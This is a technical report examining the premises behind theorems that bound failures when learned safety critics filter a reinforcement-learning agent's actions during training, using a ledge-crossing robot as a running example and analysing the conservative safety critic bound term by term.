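# What the Safety Guarantees of Learned Safety Critics Assume

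## What a safety critic is and how it guards training

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later on. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a network controller, learns by trial and error. The critic is meant to prevent the worst errors during training. It scores each action the agent proposes, and the agent doesn't take actions that score too high. Since 2020, several research groups have proved that failures during this kind of training stay below a limit. Each proof rests on assumptions, and it isn't obvious how much of the safety comes from the critic and how much from those assumptions.

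At each step, a robot crossing a ledge is in some *state* (its position and speed) and picks an *action*, either keeping to the wall or walking along the edge. It then enters a new state and receives a number, the *reward*, which is higher along the edge because that route is quicker. A *policy* is the rule, usually partly random, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the crossing, from a fresh start until time runs out or the robot falls. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process.

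Learning algorithms usually count later rewards for less. Each further step multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now, and the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100, the effective horizon. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the policy earns from there on average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definitions:

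$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

In $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the first action is fixed to $a$ and the policy chooses the rest. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better that first action is than the policy's usual choice.

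A designer could put falls into the reward as a penalty, but then enough speed can pay for a fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives further reasons not to treat safety as one more reward term: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and it may be unacceptable even during training. A *constrained* Markov decision process therefore keeps two accounts. Next to the reward there is a cost, and the task is to earn as much reward as possible while the expected cost stays under a limit $d$:

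$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C(\pi) \le d.$$

In most work on safety critics, the cost is a failure signal $c(s)$, equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else. The episode ends at the first failure, so its undiscounted costs add up to either 0 or 1, and the average of this sum across episodes is the probability of failing in an episode. The limit then becomes a tolerated failure level, χ. With χ = 0.03, the designer accepts up to three falls in a hundred crossings on average.

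### How the critic learns

The failure signal only reports a fall once it has happened. A critic has to turn that into a warning several steps earlier, and it does so with a Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write it in its clearest form:

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

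where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that π picks there. If $s$ is already a failure, the value is 1 and nothing later matters. Otherwise the value is γ times the average value one step on. Solved over all states, this gives the discounted probability of a later failure: a fall $t$ steps away counts as $\gamma^t$ of a fall.

In practice $Q_C$ is a neural network. The agent stores each step as a record of state, action, next state and failure label. For every record, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation using a delayed copy of the network, so that the target doesn't shift with each update. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. *MESA* (2021) uses the same loss. After enough passes, the failure label of 1 at the foot of the ledge also raises the network's estimates for the steps that led there.

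The superscript π matters because the value of a step depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose each edge step carries a fall probability of 0.001. If a robot takes one edge step and then keeps to the wall, the equation gives that step a value of 0.00099. If the robot keeps walking along the edge, the same step gets about 0.09. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Learning to be Safe* when choosing training data. Records from a reckless early policy make even cautious actions look dangerous, because reckless ones follow them. They therefore train their critic on data from the policy that the critic restrains.

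In control theory, "safety critic" can also mean a function whose sign marks the boundary of a safe region. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes critics of this kind, learned from a measure of distance to failure. The theorems about failure probability mostly concern critics learned from failure labels, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

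### What happens to a risky action

The simplest response to a veto is to sample another action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. The robot samples an action from the current policy and executes it only if the critic's value is at or below a veto threshold ε. Otherwise it samples another, up to 100 times. If no action passes, the robot executes the one with the lowest value, even though that value is above ε.

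Their threshold ε also changes between training rounds, and equals $(1-\gamma)$ times χ minus the quantity $(1-\gamma)$ times the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, a round without failures gives ε = 0.0003. The algorithm initially sets the previous failure rate to χ, so the first threshold is zero. Any action with a predicted risk above zero then fails the test, and the algorithm uses the least-risky rule instead.

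Srinivasan and colleagues filter in much the same way, discarding the sampled actions above the threshold and choosing among the rest. If none remain, they too fall back on the safest candidate. They observed that these fallback actions tend to steady the robot but reduce its reward for the rest of the episode.

Another policy can also take over. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a separate recovery policy that acts whenever the critic's value for the learner's proposed action exceeds the threshold. They train it to lower that value, starting with stored examples of violations. When the recovery policy acts, they record the outcome under the action the learner proposed. Otherwise, if the learner proposed the edge and the recovery policy stepped to the wall, the robot's survival would be recorded under the wall step. The learner would then get no information about its own proposal and might go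 on making it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) starts with an existing backup policy and uses a relative test. It vetoes a proposed action if the action's risk exceeds that of the backup policy's action in the same state by more than η. In a state where even the backup policy is very likely to fail, an absolute threshold would reject every action, while the relative test lets the learner act. A more recent variant, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), modifies the proposed action until it is consistent with the critic.

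Besides vetoing single actions, a critic can constrain the learner's updates. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on predicted risk that rises while the policy exceeds the risk limit and falls when it doesn't. Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine this with a cap on how much one update can change the policy, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They need the cap because the data come from the old policy and become less informative about the new one as the two policies differ more.

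With a veto in place, the agent on the ledge follows the filtered policy instead of the learner's own, and a safety bound on one policy does not establish a bound on the other. A learner that proposes stepping off the edge at every step can avoid falling while a good filter blocks those actions, then start falling once the filter is removed. Wagener and colleagues prove separate bounds for the policy with and without the filter.

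Safety critics reduce failures in experiments. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot with a critic fell around 5 percent of the time while learning to run faster, about a third as often as the same learner without one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50 percent below those of earlier methods. These results are measurements on particular simulated robots, whereas a theorem is supposed to give a limit on failures before anyone switches the robot on.

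### Why training is harder to keep safe than its result

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's goal as achieving high reward while satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. Deployment is easier because the finished policy no longer changes. An engineer can test it a thousand times in a simulator or above a net, count the falls, and refuse to release it if there are too many. During training, the policy changes with every update, so earlier counts describe older policies, and each new policy may first be tested on a real ledge.

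Keeping an agent safe during training is harder than making its final policy safe, and many algorithms for constrained decision processes don't attempt it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged. Until then, the agent can't be sure how the environment will respond to its actions. The danger is greatest when it tries new states or actions, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), and it can't improve without trying some. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) say that an agent may earn less than the best possible reward while it learns, but must respect the safety limit in every episode.

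The critic learns to predict failures from examples of failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent cannot avoid all failures if it trains purely online with only a binary failure signal. Even with χ set to 0, they saw quite a few failures, which they attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training, when the agent also knows least. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen thresholds only after about 500 episodes.

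Knowledge from outside the training run can help. Srinivasan and colleagues first train the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues use stored records of violations, which people can collect under supervision. Wendl and colleagues begin with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. Vignola and colleagues note that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown environment. The theorems include this outside knowledge as premises, so a guarantee is only as reliable as that knowledge.

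### The ledge, and a test for premises

The ledge example will be a common basis for comparison. Episodes last 500 steps, γ is 0.99 and χ is 0.03, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments. The robot never falls while walking along the wall, but each step on the edge ends in a fall with probability $p$, the only free parameter. A robot that walks the edge for a whole episode falls with probability $1-(1-p)^{500}$, which is 39 percent at $p$ = 0.001 and 4.9 percent at $p$ = 0.0001. This probability equals χ at about $p$ = 0.00006, or one fall in roughly 16,400 edge steps.

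Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar task, which they call the drunk spider. The agent can cross a narrow bridge between two pits of lava or take a long way round, and noise disturbs its movements. It took the detour when the permitted failure probability was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. The ledge task is easier than most real tasks because a perfectly safe action is always available, so a guarantee that fails there probably won't do better on a real robot.

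A premise matters if relaxing it makes the conclusion fail or weaken by an amount we can state. Suppose a guarantee rules out every action with a failure probability above ε, on the premise that the critic is exact. If the critic reports half the true risk, actions with a true risk of up to 2ε pass, so the guarantee is weaker by a factor of two. If the critic reports zero risk everywhere on the edge, it never vetoes an action there, and the guarantee fails completely. At $p$ = 0.001, a robot that prefers the edge then falls in 39 percent of its crossings.

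Other premises don't affect the safety guarantee. Wagener and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, but their safety bound for the filtered policy contains no reward term, so rewards a thousand times larger would not change it. Some of the premises that matter most are also the hardest to verify.

The theorems fall into four families. Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the failure probability after each policy update by training the critic to overstate risk and capping the size of the update. Srinivasan and colleagues show that every policy during later training stays within the threshold if the critic is exact and the earlier data cover everything the agent will meet. Wagener and colleagues bound the filtered policy's risk by an estimate of the backup policy's risk plus an allowance for critic error and the extra risk the veto lets through. Model-based guarantees, such as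 the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), require a learned model of the environment whose stated error range contains what really happens.

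## Which failures a bound counts

At $p$ = 0.001, the ledge robot that stays on the edge throughout falls in 39 percent of its crossings. A perfectly accurate safety critic with γ = 0.99 would estimate a risk of about 9 percent at the start of a crossing. The robot falls on 0.1 percent of its steps, and about 3,900 times in 10,000 crossings. Papers on safety critics use "probability of failure" for several of these figures, though all of them describe the same behaviour. The robot exceeds a 10 percent limit on falls per crossing but meets the same limit on the critic's discounted figure.

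Some papers contain more than one of these quantities. Srinivasan and colleagues state their objective as a limit on the chance that a visited state is a failure, which is the 0.1 percent figure here. But the lemma they prove is about the discounted probability of a later failure, which is the 9 percent figure.

### Discounted and undiscounted failure

The robot's first fall comes at step $t$ with probability $p(1-p)^{t-1}$. The two percentages differ only in how they weight that event:

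$$\sum_{t=1}^{500} p(1-p)^{t-1} \approx 0.39, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{500} \gamma^t\, p(1-p)^{t-1} \approx 0.09.$$

Late falls add very little to the second sum. A fall at step 350 has a weight of $0.99^{350}$, or about 0.0297. A robot that always falls at step 350 therefore meets a discounted limit of 0.03, even though it never finishes a crossing.

The discounted figure is still a probability, but of a different event. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) explains that if an episode ends after each step with probability 1−γ, the discounted safety value is exactly the probability that no violation happens before the end. With γ = 0.99, such episodes last 100 steps on average, and only 3 percent of them reach step 350. Discounting is the right measure for a task that ends at random in this way, but not for a crossing that takes 500 steps.

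Wagener and colleagues are explicit about this weighting. Their constraint averages the probability of staying safe over every possible horizon $h$:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr(\text{no failure in the first } h \text{ steps}) \ge 1-\chi.$$

They show that this amounts to a limit on expected discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, horizons shorter than 100 steps account for 63 percent of the weight, and horizons of 500 steps or more account for 0.7 percent.

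The limit in Srinivasan and colleagues' lemma also applies at every state that the filtered policy reaches, not only the start. One step before its certain fall, the doomed robot has a discounted risk of 0.99, so an exact critic would veto the action. But it would still allow a small, steady risk. By the formula above, $p$ = 0.00031 gives a discounted risk of 0.03 at every step, yet a robot that keeps taking that risk falls in about 14 percent of its 500-step crossings.

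Wendl and colleagues set their limit from the start of the episode. Before each action, their algorithm adds the discounted cost so far to $\gamma^t$ times the predicted cost from there on, and hands over to the backup policy if the total reaches the limit. Suppose a fall costs 1, the limit is 0.03, and the learned model has no uncertainty left. From step 349 onwards $\gamma^t$ is below 0.03, so even an action that is certain to cause a fall passes the test. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which promises that the expected discounted cost stays under the limit in every episode. (The theorem also assumes that cost varies continuously, so a 0-or-1 fall label fits it only approximately.)

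Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the failure probability as an undiscounted expected sum of failure signals, but their proof relies on an inequality from Achiam and colleagues that holds for discounted values. If we go by the proof, χ = 0.03 limits the discounted figure, and a robot with the steady risk just described would satisfy it while falling in 14 percent of crossings. In their experiments they avoid this problem by counting actual failures per episode. They also use that count to set the veto threshold, which makes the filter stricter because the actual rate is never lower than the discounted one.

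### Why critics discount

One reason to discount later costs is to keep the total finite. In an endless episode, a cost that can recur at every step would otherwise add up without limit. This matters little for a failure that ends the episode.

The more important reason has to do with learning. Write $\mathcal{B}Q$ for the result of applying the right-hand side of the critic's Bellman equation to an estimate $Q$. For any two estimates,

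$$\max_{s,a}\big|\mathcal{B}Q_1(s,a)-\mathcal{B}Q_2(s,a)\big| \le \gamma \max_{s,a}\big|Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)\big|.$$

Each pass shrinks the largest disagreement by at least the factor γ, a property called contraction, so repeated passes bring every starting estimate to the same answer. Without discounting, this can fail even at the wall. If the robot stays there forever, the undiscounted equation only requires the risk there to equal itself, so 0, 0.5 and 1 all satisfy it. With γ = 0.99, the equation becomes $Q = 0.99\,Q$, whose only solution is the correct answer, 0. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the same reason for discounting critics that learn from a distance to failure, and adds that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

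Discounting never reduces a possible failure's contribution to zero, because every weight $\gamma^t$ is above zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a matching result for the probability of safely reaching a known set of states, showing that the discounted and undiscounted values are positive in the same places. So the two limits agree if the designer tolerates no failures, but they differ once χ is above zero.

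Whether discounting makes a critic's estimate cautious depends on what the critic predicts. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal safely. Discounting understates that probability, which makes the estimate too cautious, and the paper adds a compensation factor that greatly reduces the excess caution. When a critic predicts failure instead, discounting understates the danger.

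### What an undiscounted limit would demand

The simplest change is to raise γ. At γ = 0.999, the edge-walking robot's discounted risk over 500 steps rises from 9 to 32 percent, which is much closer to the true 39 percent. Raising γ also slows learning. The contraction inequality guarantees that an error halves within 69 passes at γ = 0.99, but only within 693 at γ = 0.999.

A designer could instead keep γ and tighten the limit on discounted cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of any failure within $T$ steps is at most $\gamma^{-T}$ times the expected discounted cost. For the ledge this factor is 152, so guaranteeing a fall probability of at most 3 percent requires a limit of about 0.0002. The factor covers the worst case, in which every fall happens on the last step, and for most robots a limit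 that low would be far stricter than necessary.

Their theory also allows a direct limit on the undiscounted probability of failing at any point in an episode. But in their experiments that constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse. They trained their humanoid robot and drone with a smoothed, discounted cost instead.

A critic doesn't need a discount when the number of steps is fixed. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) computes exact undiscounted values backwards from the final step, so it doesn't need contraction. Such a critic must also take time as an input, because an edge position is less dangerous with 10 steps left than with 400.

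*RECREG* (2026) sets a risk budget for each step. Its theorem requires that the backup policy alone keeps the failure probability at or below χ from every starting state, and that the step budgets add up to no more than χ. The filtered policy's undiscounted probability of ever failing is then at most χ. For χ = 0.03 and 500 steps, equal budgets are 0.00006 each. If the run has no last step, equal budgets would add up to infinity, so the budgets have to shrink towards zero, and the learner can take almost no risks late in a long run.

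### One episode and the whole run

All of these limits apply to a single episode or to the future from a single state, but training takes thousands of episodes. A limit of χ = 0.03 permits about 300 expected failures in 10,000 episodes. A robot exactly at the limit is more likely than not to fall within 23 episodes, and has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 100 without a fall. The designer would have to set χ to 0.000003 to reduce the expected number of falls across all 10,000 episodes to 0.03.

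Bharadhwaj and colleagues do prove a bound on total failures. They shrink the limit χ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the updates, and run one episode after each update. Total failures then grow no faster than $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps collected and $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The permitted total keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If χ starts at 0.03, the shrinking limit permits about 6 failures in 10,000 episodes, compared with 300 if χ stayed at 0.03, not counting the theorem's allowance for estimation error.

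This result is of little use for robots. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the number of states and the bound are both infinite. The paper's own experiments use continuous control tasks and keep χ fixed during training.

### Averages, confidence and certainty

Vignola and colleagues stress that a limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee that any particular episode stays under it. If costs vary in size, an expected cost of 1 could mean a small bump in every episode, or damage worth 100 in one episode out of 100. This ambiguity disappears when a failure ends the episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when failures can recur, the probability of at least one never exceeds the expected number. A designer can therefore limit the probability conservatively by limiting the expected number, provided failures are summed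 without discounting.

Many theorems add that the bound holds "with high probability", at least 1−ω. This second probability concerns the data the agent happened to collect and the model it happened to fit. The robot can still fail at a rate of up to χ when the bound holds, and the theorem gives no limit on the failure rate when it doesn't.

The guarantees also differ in whether ω covers one update or the whole run. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee holds for all episodes with probability 1−ω, and Vignola and colleagues' with probability 1−2ω. Mestres and colleagues' ω applies to each update, so after $K$ updates their confidence is 1−$K$ω. With ω = 0.01, it reaches zero after 100 updates. Choosing a smaller ω fixes this with relatively few extra trial episodes, because the number needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/ω. Spreading a total shortfall of 0.05 over 1,000 updates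 takes less than three times as many episodes per update as allowing 0.05 for a single update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state their bound for every update, but it is unclear whether their ω covers all updates together.

The strictest guarantees hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) seeks policies that meet their cost limit in this sense, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this even during training. If an almost-sure limit forbids all falls, the ledge robot must never step on the edge, however small $p$ is. Sometimes no policy can comply. For example, Wendl and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which can in principle push a robot any distance, so a fall may always be possible.

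Even an almost-sure guarantee can be weak if it limits a discounted sum. One formulation in Wachi and colleagues' survey requires the discounted cost of each episode to stay under a limit with probability 1. The robot that falls at step 350 of every crossing satisfies this requirement when the limit is 0.03.

### Which policy each theorem covers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' main theorem covers the learner's own policy after an update, not the filtered policy that collects the data. Most of the other papers' guarantees cover the filtered policy directly. *ProSh* (2025), for example, gives a guarantee for its shielded policy at every step of the algorithm, with slack that grows with the critic's error. Wagener and colleagues' bound for the unfiltered policy includes an extra term for how far training stopped short of the best policy.

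| Theorem | What it limits | Discounted? | Policy covered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues, each update | Failure probability per episode | Defined without, proved with | Learner's own | 1−ω |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues, whole run | Total number of failures | As above | Learner's own | 1−ω |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Probability of later failure, from any state reached | Yes | Filtered | No ω; assumes an exact critic |
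| Wagener and colleagues, training | Failure probability from the start | Yes | Filtered | No ω |
| Wagener and colleagues, deployment | Failure probability from the start | Yes | Learner's own | No ω |
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost per episode | Yes | Filtered | 1−ω for all episodes together |
| Vignola and colleagues | Expected cost per episode | No | Each policy chosen for execution | 1−2ω for all episodes together |
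| Mestres and colleagues | Failure probability or expected cost per episode | Either | Learner's own | 1−$K$ω for $K$ updates |
| *RECREG* | Probability of ever failing | No | Filtered | No ω |

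## The conservative safety critic theorem, term by term

The bound that Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove for each policy update has four terms:

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The left side is the failure probability of the learner's new policy, and the bound holds with probability at least 1−ω. On the right, χ is the tolerated failure level. The sampling error ζ is the gap between the failure rate measured in the agent's last round of episodes and the true rate. The overestimation margin Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the added risk of the new policy's actions. It is subtracted because an update that passes a test with overstated risks is safer than the test indicates.

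The last term accounts for the change in policy. κ is the policy-step limit, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage in any state (it is unrelated to the veto threshold ε). This is the most that the robot's risk would change, across all states, if it took one step under the new policy and then returned to the old one.

The bound stays near χ only if the critic overestimates risk by enough to offset the last term, which it can't do at the settings used in the paper's experiments.

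### A critic trained to overstate risk

The critic's training objective adapts conservative Q-learning. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for agents that learn from stored data and can't try actions out. Such an agent has poor value estimates for actions that rarely occur in the data. Some of these estimates are far too high by chance, and a policy that maximises estimated value will pick those actions. The method therefore adds a penalty that pushes estimates down for the actions the policy favours and up for the actions in the data.

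For a safety critic, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accordingly reverse the sign of the penalty:

$$\min_{Q_C}\;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-\mathcal{B}Q_C(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The squared part is the usual critic loss. The part in front of it raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy picks and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the stored data. The conservatism weight α sets the strength of both effects.

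If the critic had a separate entry for every state and action, we could solve this exactly. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each pass,

$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathcal{B}Q_C(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the stored data come from a ledge robot that chose the edge at half of its steps, and a policy update has raised that share to 57 percent, about the largest change that κ = 0.01 allows. With α = 0.5, the weight used in the paper's experiments, the penalty raises the estimated risk of an edge step by 0.07 and lowers that of a wall step by 0.07. The critic's risk estimate is then about 0.01 too high on average over the new policy's choices.

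The penalty depends on how the update changes the robot's behaviour, not on how dangerous each step is. If the update had moved the robot towards the wall, the same formula would have raised the estimated risk of a step towards the wall by 0.07 and lowered the estimate for a step towards the edge. At $p$ = 0.001, the true risks of the two steps differ by about 0.001, so the safer step would end up with the higher estimate. A step straight off the ledge, with a risk near 1, would still rank as the worst.

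Kumar and colleagues prove that their estimate is cautious when averaged over the policy's actions, but show that it may not be cautious for a single action. A simpler version of their objective, without the term for actions in the data, gives a cautious but looser estimate for every action. The safety critic uses the version that is guaranteed to be cautious only on average, even though it vetoes single actions by comparing their estimates with a threshold.

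In each round of training, the agent first runs a batch of episodes with the veto in place. The algorithm then updates the policy, the critic and the Lagrange multiplier from the stored steps. If a policy update exceeds κ, the algorithm shrinks it and tries again, up to 20 times, and leaves the policy unchanged if all attempts fail.

### Deriving the bound

The last term comes from Achiam and colleagues, who start from an exact identity. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

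$$V_C(\pi')-V_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state. Nobody has run the new policy yet, so these shares are unknown. The algorithm has data only on the states that the old policy visited, and it uses $d^{\pi}$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$.

This substitution causes an error of at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the total difference between the two sets of shares. A robot that picks different actions ends up in different places, and one early change can affect the rest of the episode. The total difference can therefore be up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average change in action probabilities, which gives the bound its second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

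The average change in action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences, known as total variation distance) is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Multiplying the pieces gives

$$\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\times\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}}=\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The other terms come from the constraint on the update. The algorithm looks for a policy that satisfies

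$$\hat V_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big]\le\chi,$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the counted failure rate and $\hat A_C$ is the advantage according to the critic. Replacing the counted rate with the true one adds at most ζ to the right-hand side. Replacing the critic's advantage with the true one subtracts Δ/(1−γ), because the critic overstated it by Δ. Adding the substitution error then completes the bound.

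Achiam and colleagues had already proved the version of the theorem with only the limit and the last term. The conservative critic contributes Δ, which is supposed to offset the last term.

### The bound at the paper's settings

The experiments use γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01. Neither the paper's theorem nor its proof includes these values, but substituting them into the bound makes the last term about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, since $\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 \approx 1{,}400$.

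The algorithm can't compute $\epsilon_C$ before an update, because it depends on the policy that the update produces. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead use a general bound, $\epsilon_C \le 2$, which makes the last term 2,800. The theorem's upper bound on a probability is then in the thousands, which is true but uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

To bring the whole bound below χ, they require

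$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}+(1-\gamma)\,\zeta.$$

Even without any sampling error, this means Δ must exceed 28. But the critic estimates a probability, so its values lie between 0 and 1. An advantage is the difference between two such values, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the critic can overstate it by at most 2.

If Δ could reach 2, the condition would hold only for κ below about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the 0.01 used in the experiments. On the ledge, one update can raise the share of edge steps from 50 to 57 percent with κ = 0.01, but only to 50.5 percent with κ = 0.00005.

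This is still too generous, because κ also limits Δ. A new policy's average advantage comes only from the actions whose probabilities changed. With critic values between 0 and 1, it can't exceed the average change in action probabilities, which is 0.07 at κ = 0.01. Δ is the difference between two such averages, the critic's and the true one, so it is at most 0.14. Lowering κ reduces the required margin and the maximum Δ by the same factor. At γ = 0.99, the required margin is therefore always 198 times the maximum Δ, and no κ satisfies the condition with the fallback value of $\epsilon_C$.

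The fallback value is pessimistic, and smaller values of $\epsilon_C$ help a good deal:

| Assumption | $\epsilon_C$ | Last term | Δ needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's fallback | 2 | 2,800 | 28 |
| Critic values between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1,400 | 14 |
| Step limit κ holds in every state | 0.07 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Ledge at $p$ = 0.001, edge steps rise from 50 to 57 percent | 0.00007 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |

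The algorithm enforces κ only as an average over states, so the third row needs an extra assumption. Under that assumption, the condition could hold for κ below about 0.0002. The condition would also require the critic to be as wrong as possible, predicting certain failure for the actions that became more likely even though they are perfectly safe, and no risk for the actions that became less likely even though they are certain to fail.

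The ledge row is far better because no single step on the ledge is very dangerous. But if the ledge had one spot where the robot could step straight off, and an update made that step 7 percentage points more likely, $\epsilon_C$ would be about 0.07 and the last term would be close to 100. This would be true even if the robot hardly ever visited that spot, because $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states.

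Much of the looseness comes from the inequality for the difference in visited states. At these settings, it allows a total difference of 14, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2. Using 2 instead would cut the last term to 200 times $\epsilon_C$ for an update of any size. The step limit therefore doesn't help this part of the proof at κ = 0.01, and would only start to help below about 0.0002.

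### Why smaller steps need a larger weight

A designer can't set Δ directly. It depends on the conservatism weight α and on how much the policy differs from the data, because the penalty is zero when the two agree. A convenient measure of the difference in a state is

$$D(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)}-1\right).$$

One pass of conservative training overstates the policy's average risk by $\alpha D(s)$. Leaving out sampling error, the condition that Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive for the weight becomes

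$$\alpha>\frac{2\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\max_s\frac{1}{D(s)}.$$

For small updates, $D$ is about twice the KL divergence. If the data come from the previous policy and every state uses the full step limit, $D$ is about 2κ, or 0.02. The condition then simplifies to

$$\alpha>\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{2\kappa}}\approx 1{,}400,$$

compared with the 0.5 in the experiments. (This is the same figure as in the last term only because κ happens to equal 1−γ.)

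κ is now in the denominator. Shrinking κ by a factor of 100 makes the last term ten times smaller, but it also raises the required weight tenfold, to 14,000. The two safeguards pull against each other. Small updates keep the old data relevant to the new policy, while the penalty only works when the policy has moved away from the data. As κ shrinks, the overstatement falls in proportion to κ, and the term it has to cancel falls only in proportion to $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

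The condition also has to hold in the worst state. If an update leaves the policy unchanged in even one state, $D$ is zero there and no finite weight is large enough. In practice, the stored data include steps from much older policies, which makes $D$ larger. But even if $D$ were 1 everywhere, which is fifty times the value above, α would have to exceed 28.

Conservative Q-learning didn't have this problem in its original setting. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the weight only has to be large enough to offset sampling error, and the required weight shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The safety critic's weight must also cover the last term of the bound, which doesn't shrink with more data.

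Raising the weight isn't a practical solution. Bharadhwaj and colleagues explain that if the critic overstates risk too much, it rejects every action and the agent stops acting. They tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with all three. If Δ were what kept failures down, a hundredfold change in the weight should have made a visible difference.

### From vetoed actions to the learner's policy

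So far the derivation has assumed that the update satisfies its constraint. The paper's Lemma 1 is meant to prove this from the veto. Its proof starts from the claim that every action in the data has a critic value at or below the threshold:

$$Q_C(s,a)\le\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C(\pi)\big).$$

An advantage never exceeds the critic value it comes from, so the same limit applies to $\hat A_C(s,a)$. The proof then averages over the new policy's actions, divides by 1−γ, and moves $\hat V_C$ to the other side, which gives the constraint.

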